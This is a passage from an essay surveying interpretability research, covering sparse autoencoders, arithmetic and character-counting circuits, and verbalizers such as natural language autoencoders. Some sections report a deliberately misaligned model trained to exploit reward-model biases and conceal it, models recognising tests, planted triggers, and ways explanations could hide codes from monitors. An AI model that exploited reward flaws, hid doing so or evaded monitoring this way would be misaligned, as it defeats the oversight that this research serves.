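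The comparison is slightly weaker evidence against autoencoders than it looks, because the partly random ones could still learn a good deal. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means that two directions are identical. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned, while two random directions in a space this large typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Still, the results show that good scores are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

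### Features that come from the dictionary

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains. A dictionary with fewer features than the model has concepts must leave some concepts out or merge several into one feature, which might then respond to both Socrates and Los Angeles. A dictionary with too many features will contain some that are never active, or several for the same concept. Paulo and colleagues compared two dictionaries for the same model and found that about 10% of the features in the 16,000-feature dictionary were active fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with about 30% in the 131,000-feature dictionary. This suggests that the larger dictionary had learned more features specific to its training data.

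The penalty on feature strengths can also favour combinations. Suppose a model represents A and B as two directions at right angles, and both are often present at a strength of 1. If every direction in the dictionary has length 1, using separate features for A and B incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them can represent the pair with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. An autoencoder with spare features can therefore lower its loss by adding one for the combination, even if the model always treats A and B separately. If A and B are unrelated in meaning, the new feature could look like an alien concept. Counting the features that nobody can name is therefore a poor way to estimate how many unnamed concepts a model has.

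Zhang and Wang also found that, across hundreds of autoencoders with thousands of features each, the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some autoencoders more than 30%. The features with the largest shares tended to be harder to interpret. An average label score doesn't reflect this, because it counts every feature equally. These dominant features would be a sensible place to look for model-native concepts, although they also tended to duplicate one another, which suggests that the autoencoder had divided the activations badly.

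### Good labels without learned concepts

A feature can have a good label even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Labels for the random copies often scored about as well as labels for the trained models, especially when the models were large.

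The random copies had no learned concepts, but they still passed on information about their input. Their features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The labels for the random copies may therefore have correctly described patterns in the text, which is a good reason to check separately whether the model uses a feature.

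*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) applies sparse autoencoders to small transformers trained on artificial languages. In a transformer that wrote arithmetic expressions, one autoencoder feature was active exactly when one more expression was needed to complete the sequence. The team fixed this feature at its highest value, at zero, and at the negative of its highest value. In the reported examples, the transformer still wrote the number of expressions each prompt needed (4, 1, 2 and 8). Changing a feature for adjectives in a simple English grammar also had essentially no effect.

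More than 99% of the sequences the transformers generated were valid, so the arithmetic model must have tracked how many expressions were left. It probably did so in a form the autoencoder missed, or in several places at once. Either would be a problem with the tool, since the concept is familiar.

Menon and colleagues added a term to the autoencoder's training objective to favour features that had predictable effects on the output when changed. Changing the adjective feature then did change the parts of speech the model produced. But the method worked only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and it found no such features for the other two languages. The method seems to favour concepts with a simple effect on the next word, so it might miss a model-native concept that affects the output less directly.

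### Where the method stands now

Researchers at the large laboratories have become less hopeful about decomposing whole models into readable parts. In December 2025, Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and their colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to safety. Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In another study, of how models behave when they recognise a test, the method that worked was simply subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another.

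Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main long-term aim had been to decompose models into interpretable components, but that over the past year it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool in June and reported work on a new version. However, the company's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of such tools "don't speak for themselves", which is one reason for interest in verbalizers. If Cammarata's neuron audits are right, researchers may also often be able to read the original neurons without a second dictionary.

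This shift makes sense for known problems, but it could make nameless concepts harder to find. Subtracting one prompt's activations from another's works when researchers already know which difference they care about. Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody was looking for, but so far an unlabelled feature is weak evidence that the model has a concept humans don't have.

### Detecting that a concept is missing

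Parisini and colleagues propose a way to detect when a list of human concepts is incomplete. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. Moving towards one pole usually means moving away from the other, but if the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances can shrink at once. The traveller has no concept of depth, so the two familiar concepts no longer fit together as expected. Parisini and colleagues call this mismatch "concept frustration".

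To look for it in a model, they train a concept bottleneck model and a sparse autoencoder on the same activations. They then measure how similar the resulting directions are, on a scale from −1 to 1, giving more weight to differences that affect an ordinary classifier's predictions. Two known concepts r and l are frustrated by an unlabelled feature j if

sign(S_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj × S_lj)

where S is the similarity between two directions. For example, suppose the known concepts have similarities of −0.7 and −0.5 with the feature. They both oppose it, so one might expect them to go together. If their similarity with each other is −0.2, they are frustrated, with a score of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If several features frustrate the same pair, the largest score counts. This isn't a logical contradiction, since three quantities can all be moderately opposed to one another, but it suggests that something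 else affects how the two concepts are related.

One test used 28,000 news headlines, some sarcastic. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the team withheld a third concept, the intensity of the sentiment. The frustration score was higher when intensity was missing than when the model had been trained with it. A test on photographs of gulls and terns, with a solid wing pattern as the missing concept, gave a similar result. In both tests the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0488). Similarities calculated without the classifier's predictions showed no difference.

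The missing concepts in these experiments were human ones that the researchers had labelled and then held back. A model-native concept could disturb the relationship between known concepts in the same way, but Parisini and colleagues didn't test one. The method would miss a concept that was unrelated to the known ones or fitted neatly with them. It also relies on a sparse autoencoder, so a feature that combined unrelated things could cause a false alarm. A correct detection gives researchers a direction in the activations to investigate, but they still have to work out what it represents.

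## Can a concept be understood before anyone can name it?

Researchers have sometimes worked out what an unfamiliar mechanism does by studying its structure before trying to describe it. The clearest cases involve arithmetic and counting.

### Adding by rotation

On a 12-hour clock, you can add 9 and 7 by turning the hand. The angle for 9 is 270 degrees and for 7 it is 210 degrees, which makes 480 degrees. A full turn is 360 degrees, so the hand ends up at 120 degrees, which is 4 o'clock. This is called modular addition, because the count starts again whenever it reaches a fixed number.

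In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) taught a small transformer to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours, training it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the model only memorised these pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get the others right too. The team found that it had learned to add by rotation.

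The network places each number a on five circles by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa) for each circle. Here w is 2πk/113, and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. It then combines the two numbers using a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

There is a similar identity for the sine. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by adding up

cos(w(a + b − c))

over the five circles. Each term is largest when c is the right answer. With a single circle that had the numbers in their usual order, the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998, which would be hard to tell apart. With the five circles the network uses, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number about −2.

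Activity throughout the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the inputs increased, so the team used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were at all strong in the network's initial representation of the numbers, and its later stages used five of those. Deleting any one of the five from the output made the predictions much worse, while keeping only those five reduced the network's error by 70%. The team also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, which increased the error by only 3%.

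In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that some similar networks learn a different method, which they called the Pizza algorithm. Roughly, it finds the point halfway between the two numbers and doubles its angle. On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 9 and 7 is 8, at 240 degrees, and doubling that gives the same 480 degrees. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a change in training settings alone can produce a different mechanism, but it also proposes a more abstract algorithm that the different versions share.

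### Numbers on a helix

Language models learn something similar from ordinary text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, which added two numbers below 100 with 77% to 98% accuracy.

They knew about the earlier work on rotation, so they applied a Fourier transform to one model's activations for the numbers 0 to 360. They found strong patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The activations for numbers below 100 also moved steadily in one direction as the numbers increased. A steady movement combined with a circular one makes a helix, like a spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore tried to describe the activation for a number a using only

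a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

which is nine quantities in all. They included 100 partly because people count in tens.

On the circle with a period of 10, the numbers 27, 37 and 87 share a position because they have the same last digit. Adding 27 and 35 on this circle gives 252 + 180 = 432 degrees, or 72 degrees after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of numbers ending in 2. On the circle with a period of 100, the same sum gives 97.2 + 126 = 223.2 degrees, which is the position of 62.

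To test whether the model used the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the one their formula predicted for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.21. Using the real activation raised it by 8.34, and using a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

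The helix probably doesn't capture everything the models represent about numbers. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, it did worse than an equally large generic summary of the activations. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step that combines two helices into the helix for the sum. Nikankin and colleagues have explained the same kind of arithmetic as a collection of rules of thumb in separate neurons.

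### Counting characters to break a line

Emails, code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. A person can see when a line is running out of room, but a language model receives tokens with no information about their lengths. To predict a line break, it has to work out how many characters are left and whether the next word will fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first released in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

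The team first tried probes and interventions, without much success. They didn't yet know that the model represents the current position and the line width separately, or that it represents the width only at line breaks. They then turned to a dictionary of 10 million features, from a method related to sparse autoencoders. Two of the features active in their example seemed to respond to the number of characters so far in the line, one between 35 and 55 and the other between 45 and 65. But dozens of features looked vaguely related to line breaks, and reading examples of text that activated them didn't make the differences clear. The team worked out what the features did by testing them on text wrapped at known widths.

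Ten of the features covered different, overlapping ranges of the character count. This suggested that they were approximating one continuous curve, so the team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, or one-dimensional manifold, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A linear probe had already predicted the count very well (R² = 0.985), which could easily have led someone to think the counts lay along a straight line.

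A curve lets the model represent 150 counts without placing them very close together or spreading them over a huge range, as a straight line would require. A curve can also be rotated. One attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, so the head responds when a line of any width is nearly full. That head alone would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

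Removing the dimensions that contained the curve made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. The team also changed the count directly in a prompt with 50-character lines. The current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten more, including its space and full stop, so the model normally breaks the line there. The team could control whether it did by swapping in the average activation for other counts.

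The team also used what they had learned to create an optical illusion for the model. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of code changes they attend to "@@" instead. When the team put "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing its length, the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and those that disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code.

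The helix description may apply only over a limited range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to a language model's activations for different character counts. The fit was good for counts from 20 to 150 (R² = 0.69) but poor when the range went up to 300 (R² = 0.18).

### What made these mechanisms possible to decode

People don't usually add by rotating helices or find the end of a line by twisting one curve against another, but these methods are easy to state in human mathematics. The researchers also knew the right answer to every problem, so they could label each input with its sum or character count, sort the activations by those labels and see what shape they made. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder for a concept without an obvious scale. For a concept nobody has thought of, researchers would have no labels to sort by.

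*Latent Assembly* (Chen, Zhang and Feng, 2026) showed that an analysis can recover some structure without labels. The team gave language models a table of records and asked for one of four fields, such as a person's job or city, from either the first or the last record, which gives eight combinations. The analysis received the activations for these combinations in an unknown order and tried all 840 ways of arranging them in a two-by-four grid. For each arrangement, it assumed that each row and each column made a fixed contribution and measured how much of the variation this left unexplained. The best arrangement left 3.5% unexplained and the next best 16.5%. When the team revealed the labels, the best arrangement had all eight combinations in the right place.

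They then tested what the activations did by taking one from a prompt asking for Alice's job and putting it into a prompt that asked for Bob's city and had a different table. Two of the three models always answered with Alice's city from the new table, and the third did so 83% of the time. The activation therefore specified which record to read, and the new prompt supplied the table and the attribute to look up.

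This is impressive, but the search was only partly blind, because the researchers had designed the task and set the analysis to look for a grid of that shape. And people already understood the operations it found, choosing a record and reading a field from it.

### A protocol for unnamed concepts

Pierucci and colleagues propose searching a model's activations without starting from a human concept. Researchers would first look for a structure that recurs across prompts and datasets. They would then test what it does and map its shape and its relations to other structures before trying to say what it means.

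Recurrence alone is weak evidence, because a model can contain many stable patterns that have little effect on its output. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for features involved in translation in two models. In each model, 22 features recurred in all four settings studied, but only one had the expected effect on translation when the researchers changed it.

For the causal test, let Z be the candidate structure and Y some measurable result, such as which tool the model chooses. The structure matters if changing it by some amount δ changes the chance of that result:

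P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Here "do" marks an intervention. Y can be something people wouldn't normally care about, as long as researchers define it exactly and measure it the same way each time.

Almost any large enough change to a model's activations will affect its output. Researchers therefore need to compare the candidate with random directions that they change by the same amount, and check that they haven't just made the model's writing less fluent. Pierucci and colleagues suggest summarising the comparison with a Bayes factor:

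P(data | the candidate has an effect of its own) / P(data | only general disruption)

A value of 20 would mean that the results were 20 times as likely if the candidate had an effect of its own.

They also recommend choosing candidates on one set of data and testing them on another. Suppose researchers try 10,000 directions that have no special effect, and each has a 1% chance of passing the test by luck. About 100 will pass, but only about one of those should pass again on new data.

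Researchers should do the causal test before interpreting the structure, because a pattern can look meaningful and still have little effect on a model's answers. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason by feeding activations back into themselves instead of writing out their steps in words. Earlier researchers had found that when one such model, Coconut, followed links through a network of facts, it showed a pattern that looked like considering several routes at once and then narrowing them down. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a comparison model with no such feedback. Removing Coconut's hidden steps also barely changed its accuracy on this task, from 98.0% to 97.8%. On arithmetic problems, the hidden steps did matter, and removing them reduced accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. The team then looked at the shape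 of the activations and found that the more a model's hidden steps influenced its answers, the more structured the changes were from one step to the next.

Mapping a structure means finding how many dimensions it has, what lies close to it and what happens when it combines with other structures. Researchers could also test whether the model treats different activations as interchangeable by swapping one for another and checking whether the later computation stays the same. This would identify a grouping that the model uses, even if nobody knew what its members had in common.

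But geometry alone can be misleading. Pierucci and colleagues point out that averaging the activations for "love" and "Gödel's second incompleteness theorem" gives a well-defined point between them. That point is interesting only if the model uses it for something.

### What you could know without a name

Pierucci and colleagues argue that knowing when a structure is active, what it is related to and what it does would be a kind of understanding, even if nobody could translate the concept. I think this is partly right. That knowledge would be enough to build an alarm that goes off whenever the structure is active, or to suppress the structure and see whether a dangerous behaviour stops.

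However, a list of effects is little help in predicting what a model will do in situations unlike the ones researchers have tested. Someone who knows that a model is counting characters can work out what it should do on a line of any length, while someone who knows only that a certain curve affects line breaks at the widths tested so far would have to run more experiments. The lack of a description matters most when a model enters unfamiliar situations, which is also when monitoring is most important.

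### Model-native or badly described?

Pierucci and colleagues would count a result as positive if researchers can find the structure reliably, changing it has specific effects, and descriptions of it remain vague or keep changing even though the structure is stable. The first two conditions show that the model uses the structure. Only the third suggests that the structure is a concept people lack, and it is the hardest to establish, because a description can also fail when the people or language models writing it do a poor job.

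*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes features that come close to meeting the third condition. When a language model labelled one of these features using examples from a single context, it often gave a specific label, such as references to genres like science fiction. With examples from many contexts, the labels became as vague as "lists or enumerations of related items". The study could not easily rule out that such a feature represents something abstract that people can't interpret. But activating these features artificially tended to make the model under study bring up the specific topic of the passage it was continuing. The features may therefore stand for whatever the current passage is about. Someone who tried to define the word "here" by listing the places it had referred to would have the same trouble, even though "here" is an ordinary concept.

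A structure can also fail to match a human category because it matches a slightly different one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder features that matched each letter of the alphabet. Only 5% of the best candidates were close matches. The most common kind of candidate covered nearly all the tokens for its letter but was typically 2.7 times too broad. For instance, the feature for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". It roughly matched "the letter near the start", a category that has no name but is easy to describe.

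Sometimes a network's method looks hard to interpret because researchers analyze it with the wrong mathematics. Networks can also learn to multiply on a clock, and earlier studies concluded that their method was more complicated and less interpretable than the one for addition, because every frequency seemed to be involved. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the extra frequencies appeared because those studies used the wrong Fourier transform. With one suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies matter.

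Multiplication becomes addition when the numbers are put in a different order. On a clock with seven hours, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. This list includes every hour except 0. In it, 2 is two steps from the start and 6 is three. Adding the steps gives five, and the number five steps from the start is 5. This is the right answer because 2 × 6 is 12, or 5 on this clock. The network multiplies by adding steps, so it can use rotation again. Before anyone tried the right transform, this mechanism could have looked like something alien.

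We could measure how much a description leaves out by scoring it like a feature label, but with people using it to predict when the structure is active. We would then compare their accuracy with that of a small network trained on examples of when the structure is active. If the network is right 98% of the time and people are right 70% of the time, the description is missing a pattern that the network learned. If both are right 70% of the time, the structure may simply lack a consistent pattern.

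Researchers could then give people more examples, better mathematical tools and more time. If a description in existing terms closed the gap, the concept would be a familiar one that nobody had described well. If people closed the gap only by practising on examples, and still couldn't explain what they were recognising, that would be better evidence for a model-native concept that people can learn. The most interesting result would be a gap that remained after all of this, though someone might still find a better description later, as happened with multiplication.

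As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have carried out the whole protocol. Pierucci and colleagues don't perform the search themselves, and all their examples of model-native concepts are hypothetical. Chen and colleagues did much of the work in the early steps, using unlabelled activations, interventions and random controls, but on a task whose concepts they already knew.

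## Can a model's activations be translated into sentences?

Researchers can train a language model, called a verbalizer, to describe another model's activations in words, instead of studying a structure until they can describe it themselves. The main difficulty is finding training data, because nobody has a collection of activations paired with correct descriptions.

### Questions with known answers

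A method called LatentQA avoids this problem by producing activations whose content people partly know. As Barez and colleagues explain, a language model writes an instruction, a question about it, and the answer. The instruction might be to talk like a pirate, and the question might be about the assistant's tone. Researchers run the target model with the instruction, record its activations, and train a second model to answer the question from the activations.

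Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a broader mix of about a million examples. Besides LatentQA's questions, these included yes/no questions, such as whether a film review was positive, and exercises in predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations. An oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. At each one, the researchers add a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

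h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

One test used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Oracles trained only on the original model named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. But Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracles often guess wrongly and are not trained to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers are often too vague to prove wrong, and that many apparent successes come from paraphrasing the text near the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to reduce these problems by using better training conversations and activations from several layers at once.

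The method has a more basic limitation for model-native concepts, because nobody can write correct training answers about a concept that nobody knows. The oracle would have to generalise to it from human concepts, and someone would have to think of a question whose answer is that concept.

### Translating there and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a verbalizer without correct answers to learn from by adding a second model, the reconstructor, which tries to recover the activation from the verbalizer's text. If it succeeds, the text must have carried a good deal of information about the activation. The two models together are a natural language autoencoder, or NLA.

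The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for four or five snippets of text describing an activation, and the activation itself takes the place of one token in the prompt. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the snippets, and a final set of weighted sums turns its own activation into an estimate of the original. If h is the activation, z is the text and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate, training tries to minimise

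L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because it affects the error only through its choice of words, and words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions z of the same activation h, each description receives a reward based on −‖h − AR(z)‖², and training makes the higher-reward descriptions more likely.

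The team measured success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The team therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asked it to summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to 0.6–0.8 for three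 Claude models, while a penalty kept the verbalizer's word choices close to what it had learned from the summaries.

In some early runs without the summaries, the verbalizer's output became garbled even as the FVE rose. So NLAs are readable mostly because of the summaries and the penalty. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, not the activations, when it wrote the summaries, so the verbalizer first learns what an outside reader would guess. It therefore starts out closer to a "human simulator" than to a "direct translator" of what the model represents.

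### What the explanations have revealed

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers then edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added a scaled copy of the difference to the model's activation:

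Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and about half the time it switched to "mouse" or "house". Some of the other completions were odd. Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at a more suitable layer.

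The edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing a plan. Another experiment reduces this worry. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. When the team changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than with a random change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the activation affected the choice, but point out that it could have represented the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output rather than a belief.

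NLAs are also useful when researchers don't know what to ask. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations kept referring to Russian long before the reply began, as though the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Finding this with an activation oracle would have required asking about the user's native language, and an oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone.

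The team also tested NLAs on a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data described a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that grade an AI's replies during training. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to find out that the model had learned about documented flaws in reward models and was exploiting them. According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders had features for individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

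This is a real improvement, though the auditor still failed in most attempts. An NLA trained on a later layer produced no reward-model terms, so the result also depended on the layer. And the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. Because that study was written in English, "known reward-model bias" is much easier to put into words than a concept that arose in training without any text about it.

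Another use is to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reports signs of such recognition in the explanations for 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Across eleven tests, making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. However, Šekrst and Geld argue that the results would have been the same if the model's internal state tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formatting. A verbalizer could write "this is a test" about a distinction that only roughly matches that description, just as a probe can be mislabelled.

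### Useful descriptions with false sentences

NLA explanations often contain confabulations. One explanation for the carrot couplet included a quoted phrase about wearing a white jacket, which was nowhere in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, included the name of a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or details, and that most false claims were at least related to the subject. Claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the FVE rose.

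Deleting true claims generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to verify individual sentences. Anthropic's researchers instead look for recurring themes and then test them with other methods. They can check a claim about the input by reading the input, but they can't check a claim about what the model is planning that way.

Training can leave false sentences in an explanation because the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the right activation. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words might be enough to identify the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without making the reconstruction worse. Similarly, you could use the description "the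 man in the red hat, who is waiting for his wife" to find someone in a crowd even if the part about his wife was false.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general version of this. Take any one-to-one rewording σ. If the verbalizer writes σ(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor reverses the change before doing anything else, then

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

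and every reconstruction score stays the same. For example, σ could swap "rewarded" and "penalized" throughout. People reading the explanations would then draw the opposite conclusion about what the model expected, and no reconstruction score could reveal the mistake. This is the earlier re-encoding argument, applied to English words.

The initial summaries make such a wholesale swap unlikely, but they also have a large effect on whether the text is plausible. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started one NLA with deliberately implausible summaries and another with normal ones:

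| Initial summaries | Final FVE | Claims judged plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Implausible | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The reconstruction was almost as good even when hardly any of the claims were believable. A few correct details may have contained most of the information, or the false claims may have varied with the input in a way the reconstructor could learn.

Denamganaï also tested how much people could learn from the explanations, using a language model as a stand-in for the reader. It had to pick the true account of a conversation out of nine, where the other eight had one or two altered claims. Denamganaï compared the score with a baseline from explanations of unrelated conversations:

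gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A reader with the full conversation gained 92% to 100%, while a reader with only the NLA's explanation gained 12% for the model Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. Readers did much better when they only had to tell which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. These are small models, so the results may not apply to the NLAs for Claude.

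### What could happen to a concept without a word

If the activation the verbalizer receives contains a model-native concept, the verbalizer might paraphrase it. For the hypothetical feature that responds to both deceptive promises and deceptive cadences in music, it could write that something has overturned an expectation, which would be true and useful but inexact.

An explanation could also leave the concept out. Explanations have fewer than 500 tokens, and the verbalizer is rewarded for reducing the total error. If a concept accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, omitting it reduces the FVE by at most 0.01, even if the concept determines whether the model tells the truth. Explanations already omit ordinary information. In another of Denamganaï's tests, the models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. A linear probe could detect from the activations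 whether the hint had caused the answer, but the explanations never mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". For example, a model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

Finally, the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop odd wording for the concept. The reconstructor might reliably treat an out-of-place phrase such as "amber ledger" as a sign that the concept is active, but people would not understand it. To look for hidden codes, the Anthropic team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text. But the FVE is an average, so losing a private phrase for one rare concept would barely change it. Removing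 contradictory claims reduced the FVE substantially, so some claims that make little sense together do help the reconstructor.

Denamganaï gave each NLA's explanations to the other NLA's reconstructor. The swap made no significant difference for Qwen's explanations, but Gemma's worked better with Gemma's own reconstructor than with Qwen's, which suggests that they rely on some private conventions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also uses an independent reconstructor, and it checks the truth of each claim separately rather than scoring the explanation as a whole.

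If researchers had already found a direction w for the concept, they could measure how well the NLA recovers that direction alone:

1 − (average of (w · (h − AR(z)))²) / (average of (w · (h − h̄))²)

A score near zero would mean that the explanations had lost the concept. If the score were high, researchers could ask people to predict from the explanations when the concept is active. Accurate predictions would show that the paraphrase works. If people failed, and the concept could no longer be recovered once the explanations were reworded in plain English, odd wording would be the likely reason.

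A text could score high without describing the concept, because the reconstructor can fill in things that usually go together. If the concept is active in nearly every contract, the reconstructor may include it just because the text contains the word "contract". The test would therefore need some contracts in which the concept is active and some in which it isn't.

### Why the unexplained part isn't a measure of foreign content

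NLAs have an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so they fail to recover 20% to 40% of the variance. Much of this could be ordinary detail that a short explanation leaves out, rather than content that doesn't fit into human language. For example, if the verbalizer writes that a line of text is nearly full, the reconstructor can't determine whether the line has 42 or 45 characters, even though the number of characters is a familiar concept.

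Part of the gap also comes from imperfect training. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half of reinforcement learning. The target model didn't change in that time, so the extra 33% of the variance must have been translatable from the start.

The explained part could include model-native concepts too, if the verbalizer paraphrased them or encoded them in odd wording, or if the reconstructor filled them in from the context. The FVE therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much of a model's content is foreign to people. It also weights differences by variance, so a large numerical difference counts for more than a small one, even if the small one changes the model's decision.

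NLAs describe one activation at a time, so they also can't show the shape that many activations form together or the steps of a computation. For example, an explanation might mention that a line was about to end, but it wouldn't reveal the twisting curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters.

### Describing differences and finding phrases

Giving a verbalizer the difference between two activations can direct it towards something it would otherwise leave out. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) first checked that NLAs could handle this kind of arithmetic. For analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they gave the verbalizer the activation for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman". Across four models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the target word (here "queen")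 when the activations came from the words themselves. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

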